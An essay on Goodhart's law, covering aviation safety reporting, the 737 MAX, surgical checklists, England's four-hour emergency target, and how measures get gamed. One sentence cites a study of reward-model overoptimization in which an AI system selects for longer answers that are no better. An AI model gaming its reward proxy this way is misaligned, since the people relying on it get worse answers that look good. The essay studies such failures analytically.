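1. She sends NASA a report within ten days. The FAA may still find that she broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if the mistake was unintentional and she has had no violation in the past five years. This protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or incompetence.
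2. Two analysts read the report within five working days, and one may phone her for details.
3. NASA removes her name, sends back the part of the form that identifies her as proof that she reported, and destroys the original.
4. If the chart needs correcting, NASA sends a warning without her name to whoever can change it. NASA can't order a correction itself.
5. The anonymous account may go into a public database, where airlines and researchers can search for similar cases.

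By the end of 2023 NASA had received 2.07 million reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge a marking that pilots could miss in bad weather. The programme's director told NBAA (2012) that the programme had never broken a reporter's confidentiality. The director also said its reports had led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during take-off, landing and other critical parts of a flight.

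Flight-data monitoring can catch mistakes that nobody reports or even notices. Airlines collect recordings from ordinary flights and search them for events such as approaches flown too fast. If many crews make the same mistake at one airport, the airline can change its training or procedures before anyone dies. These methods probably helped to reduce deaths, but the long decline in them doesn't show by how much, because aircraft and navigation equipment also improved.

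### What would happen if regulators ranked airlines by near misses

NASA received about 400 reports a month early on and 8,841 a month in 2023. Reports increased 22-fold while the risk of death fell steeply, so the number of reports is a very poor measure of danger. The number also depends on how many people fly, how easy it is to report, and how much crews trust the system.

If a regulator ranked airlines by reported near misses, an airline could improve its position by flying more safely or by discouraging pilots from reporting them. Discouraging reports would be quicker and cheaper, and the airlines with the most honest crews might rank worst. This is a prediction from incentives, and no airline in the cases described here has faced such a ranking. But investigators in Washington found that the numbers of reported and actual close encounters can differ greatly even when nobody gains from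 a low count.

### Close encounters near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. Jennifer Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents independently of the FAA. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, sets out what several sources had recorded about close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport:

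| Source | Average per year |
|---|---|
| Army reports of near misses | 0 |
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports of close calls, 2020–2024 | 18 |
| Radar, within 500 feet on two helicopter routes, 2018–2025 | 67 |
| Automated detection, within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, 2021–2024 | 4,680 |

Many of the 4,680 encounters were probably harmless, because aircraft can safely pass within a mile of each other if the pilots can see each other. Passing within 500 feet is much more worrying, and it happened more than once a week.

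The Army's count of zero was poor evidence of safety because its pilots made little use of the reporting system and it had no flight-data monitoring for helicopters. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that 49 per cent of helicopters on the route involved in the accident had exceeded the route's altitude limits at least once.

The FAA had far more information. Its automated system flagged for review 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but staff classified none of them as a near midair collision. Homendy describes these reviews as subjective and mostly about whether anyone had broken a rule. The rules allowed helicopter pilots to keep clear of aeroplanes by sight, so an encounter could be dangerous without breaking any rule.

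Some FAA employees told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety problems. One specialist, who would speak only after she had retired, said that staff had not reported events as required. But the airport's controllers said they were comfortable using their confidential system, which received 520 reports about the airport between 2011 and 2023. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving or closing the helicopter route, but the FAA did not act on the proposal. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the placement of that route so close to a runway approach first among the causes. Suppressed reports may have contributed, but the larger failure was that managers did not act on the warnings they had.

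The NTSB wants the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them. Publicity should distort a count taken from radar less than a count of voluntary reports, because pilots can't lower the radar count by keeping quiet.

### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator certifies that its design meets the safety rules. Certification is a process measure. The FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees. For the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognize a false activation and respond within seconds.

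Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots from older 737s to the MAX without expensive simulator training. It had agreed to cut the price for Southwest Airlines by $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. The FAA didn't require it, and Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

False sensor readings then triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China and many other countries grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

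Certification missed a danger that appeared in the accident count only after people had died. Foreign regulators were a useful independent check because they could ground the aircraft without waiting for the agency that had approved it.

### Whether airlines were ever under pressure to improve the number

ICAO aspires to zero deaths, but governments don't generally pay airlines for a low accident rate the way Gavi paid for reported vaccinations. The pressure comes mostly from crashes, which destroy expensive aircraft, lead to lawsuits and frighten customers away, so an airline would want to avoid them even if nobody published the rate. This makes airline safety a weaker counterexample to Goodhart's law than its record suggests, because most of the pressure is to prevent crashes, with very little to improve the proxy, the published accident rate.

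The cost of a crash doesn't fully align the interests of airlines and manufacturers with those of passengers. Spending less on safety saves money every year, while the resulting crash may be decades away or never happen. Boeing had a lot to lose from a crash and still let a dangerous design into service. Accident rates also vary widely among airlines, although all of them have reason to fear a crash. In 2025, IATA's members had 0.72 accidents per million flights, compared with 3.09 for other airlines. Airlines based in North Asia had 0.16, and those based in Africa had 7.86. Membership may not have caused the first difference, since well-run airlines may be more likely to join, and aircraft and airports differ between regions. But if fear of a crash were enough to make flying safe, the gaps should be much smaller.

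## Surgical checklists and emergency waiting targets in hospitals

Fatal airline accidents are too rare for one airline to learn much from counting its own, but deaths after surgery are common enough for researchers to check whether hospitals that do better on a process measure also lose fewer patients. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) cites death rates of 0.4 to 0.8 per cent for inpatient surgery in industrialized countries. Researchers have made this comparison for a checklist that surgical teams read aloud. They have also estimated how many deaths England prevented by limiting the time patients spend in emergency departments, a target that managers could lose their jobs for missing.

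### Three pauses in an operation

The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items. The team stops at three points to confirm aloud that it has taken the basic precautions:

1. *Sign in*, before the anaesthetic. The patient confirms their identity, the operation and their consent. Staff check for allergies, a difficult airway and a risk of heavy bleeding, and make sure that the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working. If the patient then stops getting enough air, the team is more likely to notice and to have the right equipment ready.
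2. *Time out*, before the first cut. Everyone gives their name and role, and the team confirms the patient, the operation and the part of the body, which guards against operating on the wrong knee. The surgeon describes the difficult steps. The team also confirms that the patient has had any antibiotics they need within the past hour, to prevent infection.
3. *Sign out*, before the patient leaves the room. A nurse confirms that the team has counted the needles, sponges and instruments, so that none stays inside the patient, and has labelled any tissue samples correctly. The team then discusses the patient's recovery.

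### Eight hospitals before and after

Haynes and colleagues introduced the checklist at eight hospitals, in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and the Tanzanian town of Ifakara. They followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it. The share of patients who died in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent (roughly 56 deaths to 32), and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent.

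The researchers also recorded whether each patient received six of the safety steps, such as antibiotics on time and a sponge count. The share who received all six rose from 34.2 to 56.7 per cent, but this score was a poor guide to which hospitals improved most:

| Hospital | All six steps, before | All six steps, after | Complications, before | Complications, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% | 94.2% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
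| 2 | 3.6% | 55.3% | 7.8% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 30.8% | 51.0% | 13.5% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 67.1% | 63.7% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 1.4% | 18.1% | 10.1% | 9.7% |
| 7 | 46.7% | 92.1% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 51.7% | 6.1% | 3.6% |

Hospital 5 had the largest fall in complications but a combined score of zero both times, because its staff still weren't doing the airway check and so no patient could receive all six steps. The share of its patients who got antibiotics properly rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. The improvement in antibiotic use probably mattered most there, but the combined score didn't reflect it.

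At hospitals 1 and 4, complications fell although the score hardly moved. The team briefings, which the score didn't include, may have helped. The fall could also be due to chance or a *Hawthorne effect*, in which people work more carefully because they know they are being studied. Haynes and colleagues found that the overall improvement did not depend on whether a data collector was in the operating room, but this is only partial evidence against a Hawthorne effect, because staff knew about the study either way.

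The study had no comparison hospitals. Before asking each hospital to adopt the checklist, the researchers told it where its care had been deficient, and that feedback may explain some of the improvement. Because the study lasted less than a year, a slow background trend is unlikely to explain such a large change. But nobody ranked these hospitals by how many checklists they completed, so the study can't show what happens to the completion rate when it becomes a target.

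### Near-perfect completion in Ontario

From July 2010, the health ministry in Ontario, Canada, required hospitals to report, for publication, the share of operations in which they had used a surgical checklist. Each hospital typically chose a coordinator, often one of its own operating-room nurses, to decide whether a team had completed the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in 92 per cent of operations in the spring of 2010 and never less than 98 per cent after that.

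Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared about 109,000 operations performed before 101 hospitals introduced a checklist with 106,000 performed afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but chance could easily explain either change.

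The fall in deaths may still have been real. A difference of 0.06 percentage points among 106,000 patients is about 64 fewer deaths in three months. The results are compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise, but not with a fall of nearly half, like the one in the eight hospitals. There was less room to reduce deaths in Ontario, where about 60 per cent of the patients went home the same day and a fifth were having eye surgery. But Urbach and colleagues also found no clear reduction in deaths among emergency patients, whose risk was much higher.

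One explanation is that the checklist does little. Urbach and colleagues pointed out that no randomized trial had yet shown that it worked, and that hospitals where deaths fell are more likely to publish their results. The other is that many teams in Ontario didn't do it properly. The province did not require formal team training, and most earlier studies with large effects had combined a checklist with extensive training or with a much broader safety programme. (Nearly all the Ontario hospitals did run some kind of education or special effort when they introduced it.)

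### Reported and actual completion

Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital that also made the checklist mandatory, where teams fully completed it in only 39 per cent of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients whose teams completed all of it. This is weaker evidence for the checklist than it seems, because a team with a dying patient may skip it, so the patients without a full checklist were probably sicker to begin with. Urbach and colleagues think this selection explains much of the difference in deaths.

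Suppose, though, that a properly completed checklist cuts deaths by 47 per cent, as in the eight hospitals, and that a partial one does nothing. If Ontario's teams completed it as often as the Dutch ones, deaths would fall by 0.39 × 47, or about 18 per cent. Both a fall of that size and no effect are within the range of Ontario's results, though the fall is only just within it. We can't tell which is right from a reported completion rate of 98 per cent or more, because a hospital could report that in either case.

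Other evidence makes such a high rate hard to believe. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports that Dr Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health wrote in an editorial on the Ontario study, "We are not there yet." *Improving Compliance With the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* describes a 2025 audit at a Sudanese hospital that began by reviewing the records of all 101 operations in a two-week period. Compliance was particularly low for items that require team members to talk to each other, and the records mentioned introductions in only 22 cases.

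Those items are also the easiest to fake. Introducing everyone and talking through the risks takes a few minutes, while ticking the box takes a second and raises the completion rate just as much. A records audit can find unticked boxes, but someone has to watch the team to catch falsely ticked ones. In *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist*, Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues (2018) sent independent observers into operating theatres at the university hospital in Graz, Austria, to follow all three pauses and rate how well teams carried them out.

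The checklist can therefore save lives even if its published completion rate no longer shows whether staff use it properly. Nobody measured actual completion across Ontario, so it is plausible but unproven that the reported rate there drifted away from real use, as Goodhart's law predicts. The death rate was still informative because, like a count of child deaths, it did not depend on how carefully staff filled in a form.

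### Four hours in an English emergency department

Hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) faced much heavier pressure over their emergency waiting target. The government announced the target in 2000 and fully enforced it from 2004. Hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, until the government lowered the threshold to 95 per cent in 2010. The goal was prompt and effective care, and the proxy was the share of patients who left the department in time.

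*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls the wider system "targets and terror". From 2001 the government gave every NHS organization a published star rating based on about 50 kinds of targets, and poor results put managers at greater risk of losing their jobs. Fines came later. According to *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019), a hospital that missed the 95 per cent level in any week in 2011–12 had to pay $300 for each patient who had stayed too long, compared with the $140 it received on average for treating a patient.

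Official figures show that the share of patients who spent more than four hours in the emergency department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. In 2004–05, the official share seen within four hours was 96 per cent, but in a survey of patients it was 77 per cent. That 19-point gap is large, even if some patients misjudged how long they waited. The survey figure had still risen from 69 per cent two years earlier, so at least some of the improvement was probably real.

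The target was one of several possible causes of the improvement. Nuffield Trust's *Fact or Fiction?* notes that large increases in NHS funding made rapid improvement easier, and that hospitals got practical help. It attributes gaming and bullying to the threats of sacking and public shaming.

### Evidence of gaming

Bevan and Hood collected several ways in which hospitals improved their figures:

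- Some brought in extra staff, or cancelled planned operations, for the period in which the government was measuring performance.
- Some left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. This could leave no ambulance free for the next emergency.
- A separate target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for emergency patients who needed one. Some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

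Extra staff do help patients, even if only for a few weeks. The ambulance queues are closer to pure gaming, because patients are no better off waiting outside than inside.

A related target, which limited waits for new eye patients, did more obvious harm. In a clear case of effort substitution, one hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

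Bevan and Hood could not say how common such practices were, because nobody audited the figures systematically. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, looked for effort substitution and gaming in data from all 155 English hospital trusts, the organizations that run NHS hospitals. They found that emergency waits fell dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of any of the harmful side effects that critics had predicted. Both findings can be right, because practices limited to a few hospitals or a few weeks may have effects too small to show up in national data.

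### What the crowd just before four hours reveals

The number of lives the target saved is hard to estimate because the target applied to every English hospital at once and no detailed records of earlier waits exist. Gruber and colleagues instead used the sharp cut-off at four hours. They examined 24.7 million emergency visits between April 2011 and March 2013 and found a very large spike in departures just before the cut-off, a pattern economists call *bunching*. Waits at a large American hospital showed no such spike.

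A spike could mean that staff falsified the times. When inspectors looked at ambulance services, which had to reach the most urgent cases within eight minutes, they found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" their response times to come in under the limit. Gruber and colleagues tested for this by looking at the last digit of each recorded wait. Honest times should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often, while invented ones tend not to. They concluded that staff had miscoded fewer than 1 per cent of the records. (This test wouldn't catch a hospital that kept a patient in an ambulance before starting the clock.)

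They then estimated the effect on deaths in three steps:

1. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of patients who left before three hours or after 400 minutes, outside the range that the target seemed to affect. The curve shows roughly how many would have left at each time in between without a target. The extra patients just before four hours match the missing ones afterwards, so these are people who would otherwise have stayed longer. They left 59 minutes sooner on average.
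2. Patients with long waits differ from those with shorter ones, and are often sicker. Moving them into the earlier group would change its death rate even if leaving sooner did them no good. The researchers calculated what the death rate would be from this mixing alone.
3. They compared that figure with the actual death rate.

Suppose 1,000 patients leave between three and four hours after arriving. Without the target, 600 of them would still have left in that time, and 2 per cent of those, or 12 patients, would die within 30 days. The other 400 would have stayed longer, and 4 per cent of those, or 16 patients, would die. If the target changed when patients left but not their risk of dying, there would be 28 deaths. If only 24 people die, the target has prevented four deaths, or one in seven.

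I've chosen these numbers to match the actual result.

Gruber and colleagues estimate that deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14 per cent, among patients whose waits the target affected. Deaths within a year of the visit fell by about 3 per cent, but from a much larger total, so most of the people saved in the first month seem to have survived the year.

The estimate depends on two main assumptions. The first is that the patients staff hurried through were similar to those who still stayed beyond four hours. The two groups were similar in age and in the share who came by ambulance, but the hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was. The second is that staff did not take time from patients who would have left within three hours. When many people in a department were close to the limit, new arrivals with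 moderately long expected waits were delayed further, but those with short expected waits were not.

Hospitals also admitted more patients, since a decision to admit ends the measured wait. The share admitted rose by 4.6 percentage points, yet patients had no more procedures and spent no longer in hospital overall. Gruber and colleagues conclude that many of the extra admissions were "placeholders" to avoid missing the target. The extra admissions raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5 per cent.

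Shorter waits, rather than these admissions, seem to have saved the lives. Deaths fell the most among patients with the most dangerous conditions. The target shortened their waits more than other patients' waits but did not increase their admissions more. When wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, but the effect on deaths was about the same. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* describes a separate study of more than 5 million patients in England, which found one extra death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours for admission.

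The same deadline can lead to both gaming and real benefit. A doctor who admits a patient after three hours and 55 minutes, only to meet the four-hour target, may make the hospital pay for an unnecessary night on a ward. The deadline may also have led the doctor to order a scan an hour earlier for someone with a serious infection.

### The target in 2026

Hospitals are now far below 95 per cent. The government's interim aim was 78 per cent by March 2026, and NHS Providers' *NHS Activity Tracker* (2026) reports 77.1 per cent for that month, the best result since July 2021. The comparison with 2021 is not fully reliable because the earlier figure leaves out 14 trusts. According to NHS England's *A&E Attendances and Emergency Admissions July 2026 Statistical Commentary* (2026), these trusts submitted no four-hour results between May 2019 and June 2023 because they were testing other standards.

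The overall figure also includes minor injury units, where most visits are short. In January 2026 it was 72.5 per cent, but NHS Providers reports 58.1 per cent for the major and specialist departments. In September NHS England announced in *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers* (2026) that record numbers of patients had been seen within four hours over the summer. With record attendance, that number can rise even if the share of patients seen within four hours does not. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, was less positive in *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for*.

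In January 2026, 13.1 per cent of patients spent more than 12 hours in the emergency department. The four-hour target counts a wait of 13 hours as the same failure as a wait of four hours and five minutes, so it gives staff no further reason to hurry once a patient has been there for four hours.

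## Which of the four failure routes each measure escaped, and why

The four-hour target in England saved lives even though hospitals gamed it, so sorting measures into those that held and those that failed would hide mixed results. The table instead rates each measure separately on the four routes described by Manheim and Garrabrant. *Closed* means any remaining gap between the proxy and the goal is too small to change the direction of the result. *Open, little used* means the proxy could have drifted from the goal by that route, but there is little sign that it did. *Exploited* means the proxy improved by that route without a matching gain in the goal, whether or not anyone intended it. Some of these ratings are judgement calls.

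| Measure | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child mortality | Closed: deaths are the outcome | Open, little used: survivors' health uncounted | Closed: only survival lowers the rate | Open, little used: mothers report the deaths |
| Vaccination, reported | Exploited: wrong population figures met targets | Exploited: coverage above 100% | Closed: a real dose protects | Exploited: clinics count their own doses |
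| Vaccination, surveyed | Open, little used: mothers forget doses | Closed: cannot pass 100% | Closed: a real dose protects | Open, little used: no payment depended on it |
| Polio search indicators | Open, little used: true paralysis rate unknown | Probably exploited: highest scores included false cases | Closed: the same search finds polio | Probably exploited: officers fill in the forms |
| Homicide | Closed: killings are the outcome | Open, little used: other harm uncounted | Open, little used: surgery lowers it too | Open, little used: needs a coroner's help |
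| Other recorded crime | Open, little used: some victims never call | Open, little used: real cuts grew harder | Closed: a prevented crime isn't recorded | Exploited: precincts write the reports |
| Outdoor air | Open, little used: few sites per city | Open, little used: unmonitored places uncounted | Closed: cleaner air lowers readings | Exploited: known dates, blocked samplers |
| Laboratory emissions | Open, little used: small beside other gaps | Exploited: tuned to one driving pattern | Exploited: cleaning stopped on the road | Exploited: software recognized the test |
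| Airline accidents | Open, little used: single years mostly chance | Closed: zero deaths is the goal | Closed: only safer flying lowers the rate | Closed: wreckage and foreign investigators |
| Checklist completion | Open, little used: score missed useful steps | Open, little used: no room above 98% | Probably exploited: a tick makes nobody talk | Probably exploited: teams tick their own boxes |
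| Four-hour waits | Open, little used: recorded times mostly accurate | Open, little used: longer waits uncounted | Exploited: some admissions helped nobody | Exploited: ambulances queued outside |

People can exploit a failure route without causing Goodhart drift. They exploited at least one route in the measures for outdoor air, recorded crime and four-hour waits, but in all three cases the underlying goal still improved, though by less than the official figures suggested.

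### Route by route

Regressional error is smallest when the measure is the outcome itself, because the measure and the goal then differ little. In the eight-hospital checklist study, the hospital where complications fell most scored zero on the safety steps, but a count of complications would have shown its improvement. Outcome counts are still subject to regressional error when the outcome is as rare as a fatal airline accident, because chance then strongly affects the count.

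Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two forms. In *model insufficiency*, a simplified rule is roughly right for ordinary cases, but optimization moves towards cases where it is wrong, as with the official assumption about how often people charge plug-in hybrids. In a *change in regime*, the relationship between the measure and the goal is itself different at the extreme. A count of deaths is fairly safe from both because it cannot fall below zero, and at zero the goal is fully met. But a count of work done can keep rising after the work is complete. Once every infant in a district has been vaccinated, any further rise in reported coverage must be error, and once officers have found every paralysed child, any further reports must be false.

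The floor protects only what the measure counts. The University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient* describes how China set targets for several hundred water monitoring stations in 2003 and used the readings to help decide which local officials to promote. A station can detect only pollution that enters the river upstream of it, so officials had reason to tighten the rules for factories just upstream and neglect those downstream, which went on polluting. The neglect of newborns under the child mortality target was much milder, since newborn deaths fell too.

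A measure fails by the causal route when the measured step doesn't produce the result. A vaccine dose protects a child regardless of who counts it, so the problem with reported coverage was that many of the reported doses were never given. Ticking a box on a surgical checklist doesn't make the surgeon tell the team about the risk of bleeding. The four-hour target rewarded some steps that can save a patient, such as an earlier scan, and others that can't, such as a placeholder admission.

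Adversarial failure depends mostly on who writes the record. Where clinics, precincts or surgical teams wrote the records their superiors judged them by, they gamed those records or probably did. Instruments take the readings for the two pollution measures, but controlling the sampler or the schedule can be as useful for cheating as writing the record. People changed what reached the instrument, or polluted when it wasn't running.

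### Cases that fit two routes, or none

The columns overlap, so the cells in a row can't simply be added up. Manheim and Garrabrant note that a teacher who changes test scores is an example of causal Goodhart if the teacher is using the scores to pursue a goal, and of adversarial Goodhart if the teacher works for someone else who is using them that way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI training, treats causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional Goodhart. In its example, informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a system that selects for length can get longer answers that are no better.

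The count of wild polio cases fits two of the failure routes, though nobody cheated. It fits the causal route because the oral vaccine that lowered the count also started outbreaks of vaccine-derived polio. It also fits the route of a change in regime, because the wild count was a fair guide to how many children polio was paralysing only while wild virus was common.

Borno's surveillance score fits none of the four routes. It was misleading because officers could not enter half the state, and it would have been misleading even if nobody had cared about it. A child mortality estimate that keeps falling for years after the last survey is also misleading whether or not anyone cares about it. Neither is a Goodhart effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, because optimization did not cause the error, but the numbers are just as misleading to anyone who trusts them.

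### Six conditions and the evidence for each

Child deaths, homicides and airline accidents came under some pressure, and the table lists no exploited failure route for them. All three measures mainly count deaths. A death is an outcome, it leaves evidence, and people outside the organization record it, so we can't tell from these cases which feature protected the measures. The cases may also be unrepresentative. Comparing measures that are alike in most other ways helps somewhat to separate the features.

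*Measuring an outcome instead of a step.* The best comparison is between Ontario's checklist completion rate and its surgical death rate, since only the death rate showed how patients were doing. The 737 MAX's certification and the crashes that followed offer a similar comparison. But measuring an outcome isn't enough to keep a measure tracking welfare, because recorded theft is an outcome and New York's police manipulated it. It isn't necessary either, because the four-hour wait target measured a step and still saved lives.

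A measure may hold up because the event it counts leaves evidence. The best comparison is between homicide, which leaves a body, and larceny, which doesn't, since the same commanders answered for both. Car theft leaves no body either, but the insurance claim makes it hard to hide, so the important factor may be that an outsider has a reason to get involved. Outdoor air is the exception, because a polluted afternoon leaves almost nothing to find a week later, yet American monitors still tracked the long-run improvement.

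A second recorder with no stake in the result is the condition with the strongest support, because researchers have tested it in a randomized experiment. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant normally hires and pays its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 473 of these plants. For a randomly chosen half, the state regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

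Under the ordinary system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to do this. The same audit firms reported more honestly at plants in the new system than at the other plants they audited, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors. Pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, presumably because their owners expected the regulator to learn the true readings. The experiment introduced the repeat visits and the accuracy pay at the same time as it changed who paid the auditor, so it can't separate the effects of these changes.

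A second recorder is little use if nobody acts on what it finds, and household surveys of vaccination had no effect on what Gavi paid for reported doses. A recorder can also come to have a stake in the result, as Fisman and colleagues argue happened to the firms that ran China's air monitors. Yang (2026), in *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*, doubts that their satellite data can prove it. Tampering would lower a station's reading but not the satellite average over a 10-kilometre square, and so would moving polluting activity from beside the station to a few kilometres away. But Yang also describes a clear case of tampering in the city of Linfen, where people blocked the inlets of monitors and sprayed the sensors, which made pollution look 30 to 50 per cent lower than it was. The authorities detained 16 people, including environmental officials and staff of the outside operator.

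One condition is that people can't predict the measurement. Two comparisons support it: American air monitors that sampled one day in six against those that sampled daily, and diesel cars before and after road tests. Even daily monitors sometimes go offline, though, and the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* found that fine-particle pollution rose when certain monitors were offline. The rise was about 4 per cent at some daily sites and 9 per cent at sites that sampled every third day, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026). In Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026), Paul Bergstrand said the analysis had not found malicious behaviour, but that someone could schedule maintenance for a day when they expected bad air.

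Homicide is the contradicting case. Everyone knows that the police count killings every day of the year, and the count held up anyway.

A measure can keep tracking welfare when real improvement is easier or cheaper than faking it. Before the Gujarat experiment, a plant could buy an audit report for about $200 to $300, less than it would usually have cost to take the readings. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often did not take all of them. Yang defends China's reform on similar grounds, arguing that a city that could once tamper with its monitors for free now had to award a valuable contract to do so. Hospital waiting times fit this explanation less well. Entering a false departure time is much easier than finding a bed, yet hospital staff seem to have done so very rarely, perhaps because they were honest or afraid of being caught. The costs have to be estimated separately, as they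 were in Gujarat, because it would be circular to conclude that faking was expensive just because nobody did it.

*Revision after failure.* The European Union's revised car tests kept working for nitrogen oxides but not for carbon dioxide, because the carbon dioxide targets still depended on laboratory results. A revision therefore has to change what manufacturers gain by doing well only in the test. Ending a bad incentive isn't always enough, since official vaccination figures did not become more accurate after Gavi closed its incentive scheme.

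### How the list compares with advice on metric design

Most of these conditions have a counterpart in *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023). Manheim advises designers to work out whether the measured thing causes the goal, ask who can change the data, imagine beforehand how people would game the metric (which he calls *pre-gaming*), and set a date for reviewing it. He also suggests randomization, mainly of the weights or rewards, but warns that people may find this unfair. Random timing, as in Gujarat's repeat visits, avoids much of that problem because the standard stays the same for everyone.

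He also suggests secrecy, but adds that it tends to stop working as people figure out what the evaluators are looking at. None of the measures that kept tracking welfare relied on it. Anyone can look up how the UN defines child mortality or what counts as a fatal accident, and knowing the definition doesn't make the number much easier to fake.

Manheim also suggests setting a standard for people to reach instead of a number to maximize. The cases give this mixed support. People gamed fixed limits by reporting results that just met them. Chinese cities reported too many days just inside the blue-sky cut-off, and Gujarat's auditors reported too many readings just below the legal standard. Manheim expects some of this, and mentions that a legal maximum on airline crews' hours may have encouraged airlines to schedule crews right up to it. Fixed limits also have an advantage he doesn't discuss.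 Because false reports cluster just inside the limit, researchers could detect them from the shape of the data.

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recommend using several metrics together, arguing that it is harder to game them all. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, but they don't report whether this worked. England's star ratings used about 50 kinds of targets, and hospitals still gamed them. Nigeria's two polio indicators both looked excellent because the same officers supplied both. Manheim improves on Thomas and Uminsky's advice by noting that extra metrics help little if people can exploit them all in the same way.

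Two of the cases support Thomas and Uminsky's second recommendation, to combine metrics with qualitative accounts. A vaccinator in Pakistan and retired police officers in New York described gaming that the official figures did not show. The updated version of the paper, Thomas and Uminsky (2022), also recommends external audits of algorithms. The Gujarat case suggests the value of such audits will depend on who chooses and pays the auditor.

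They also want the people whom a metric affects to help design it. In several of the cases, those people helped more by keeping part of the record. Mothers reported their children's deaths, car owners insisted on police reports, and English patients said in a survey how long they had really waited. None of them had anything to gain from making the official figure look good.

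## Selection bias and weak pressure as explanations of the successes

Anyone looking for measures that kept tracking welfare will pick child deaths, homicides and airline accidents because they succeeded, so these examples are poor evidence of how often targeted measures succeed. They may also be poor evidence against Goodhart's law if nobody tried very hard to improve them.

### What a list of examples can't show

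Suppose governments have set targets for 100 measures, and 20 of them kept tracking their goals. A researcher looking for successes finds 80 per cent of those 20. She also includes 10 per cent of the 80 failures by mistake, perhaps because their drift from the goals hasn't shown yet. Her list has 16 successes and 8 failures, so its success rate is 67 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for all 100 measures.

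The 100 targets include one success for every four failures, but her list has two successes for every failure. The odds of success are eight times higher on her list because it includes 80 per cent of the successes and only 10 per cent of the failures. A reader who knew those two percentages could correct for the difference, but nobody knows them for a real list.

Collections of Goodhart failures have the same bias. If 80 of 100 targeted measures track welfare, and a collector finds 16 of the 20 failures but wrongly includes 8 of the successes, then 16 of the 24 cases on his list are real failures. The list would suggest a failure rate of 67 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent.

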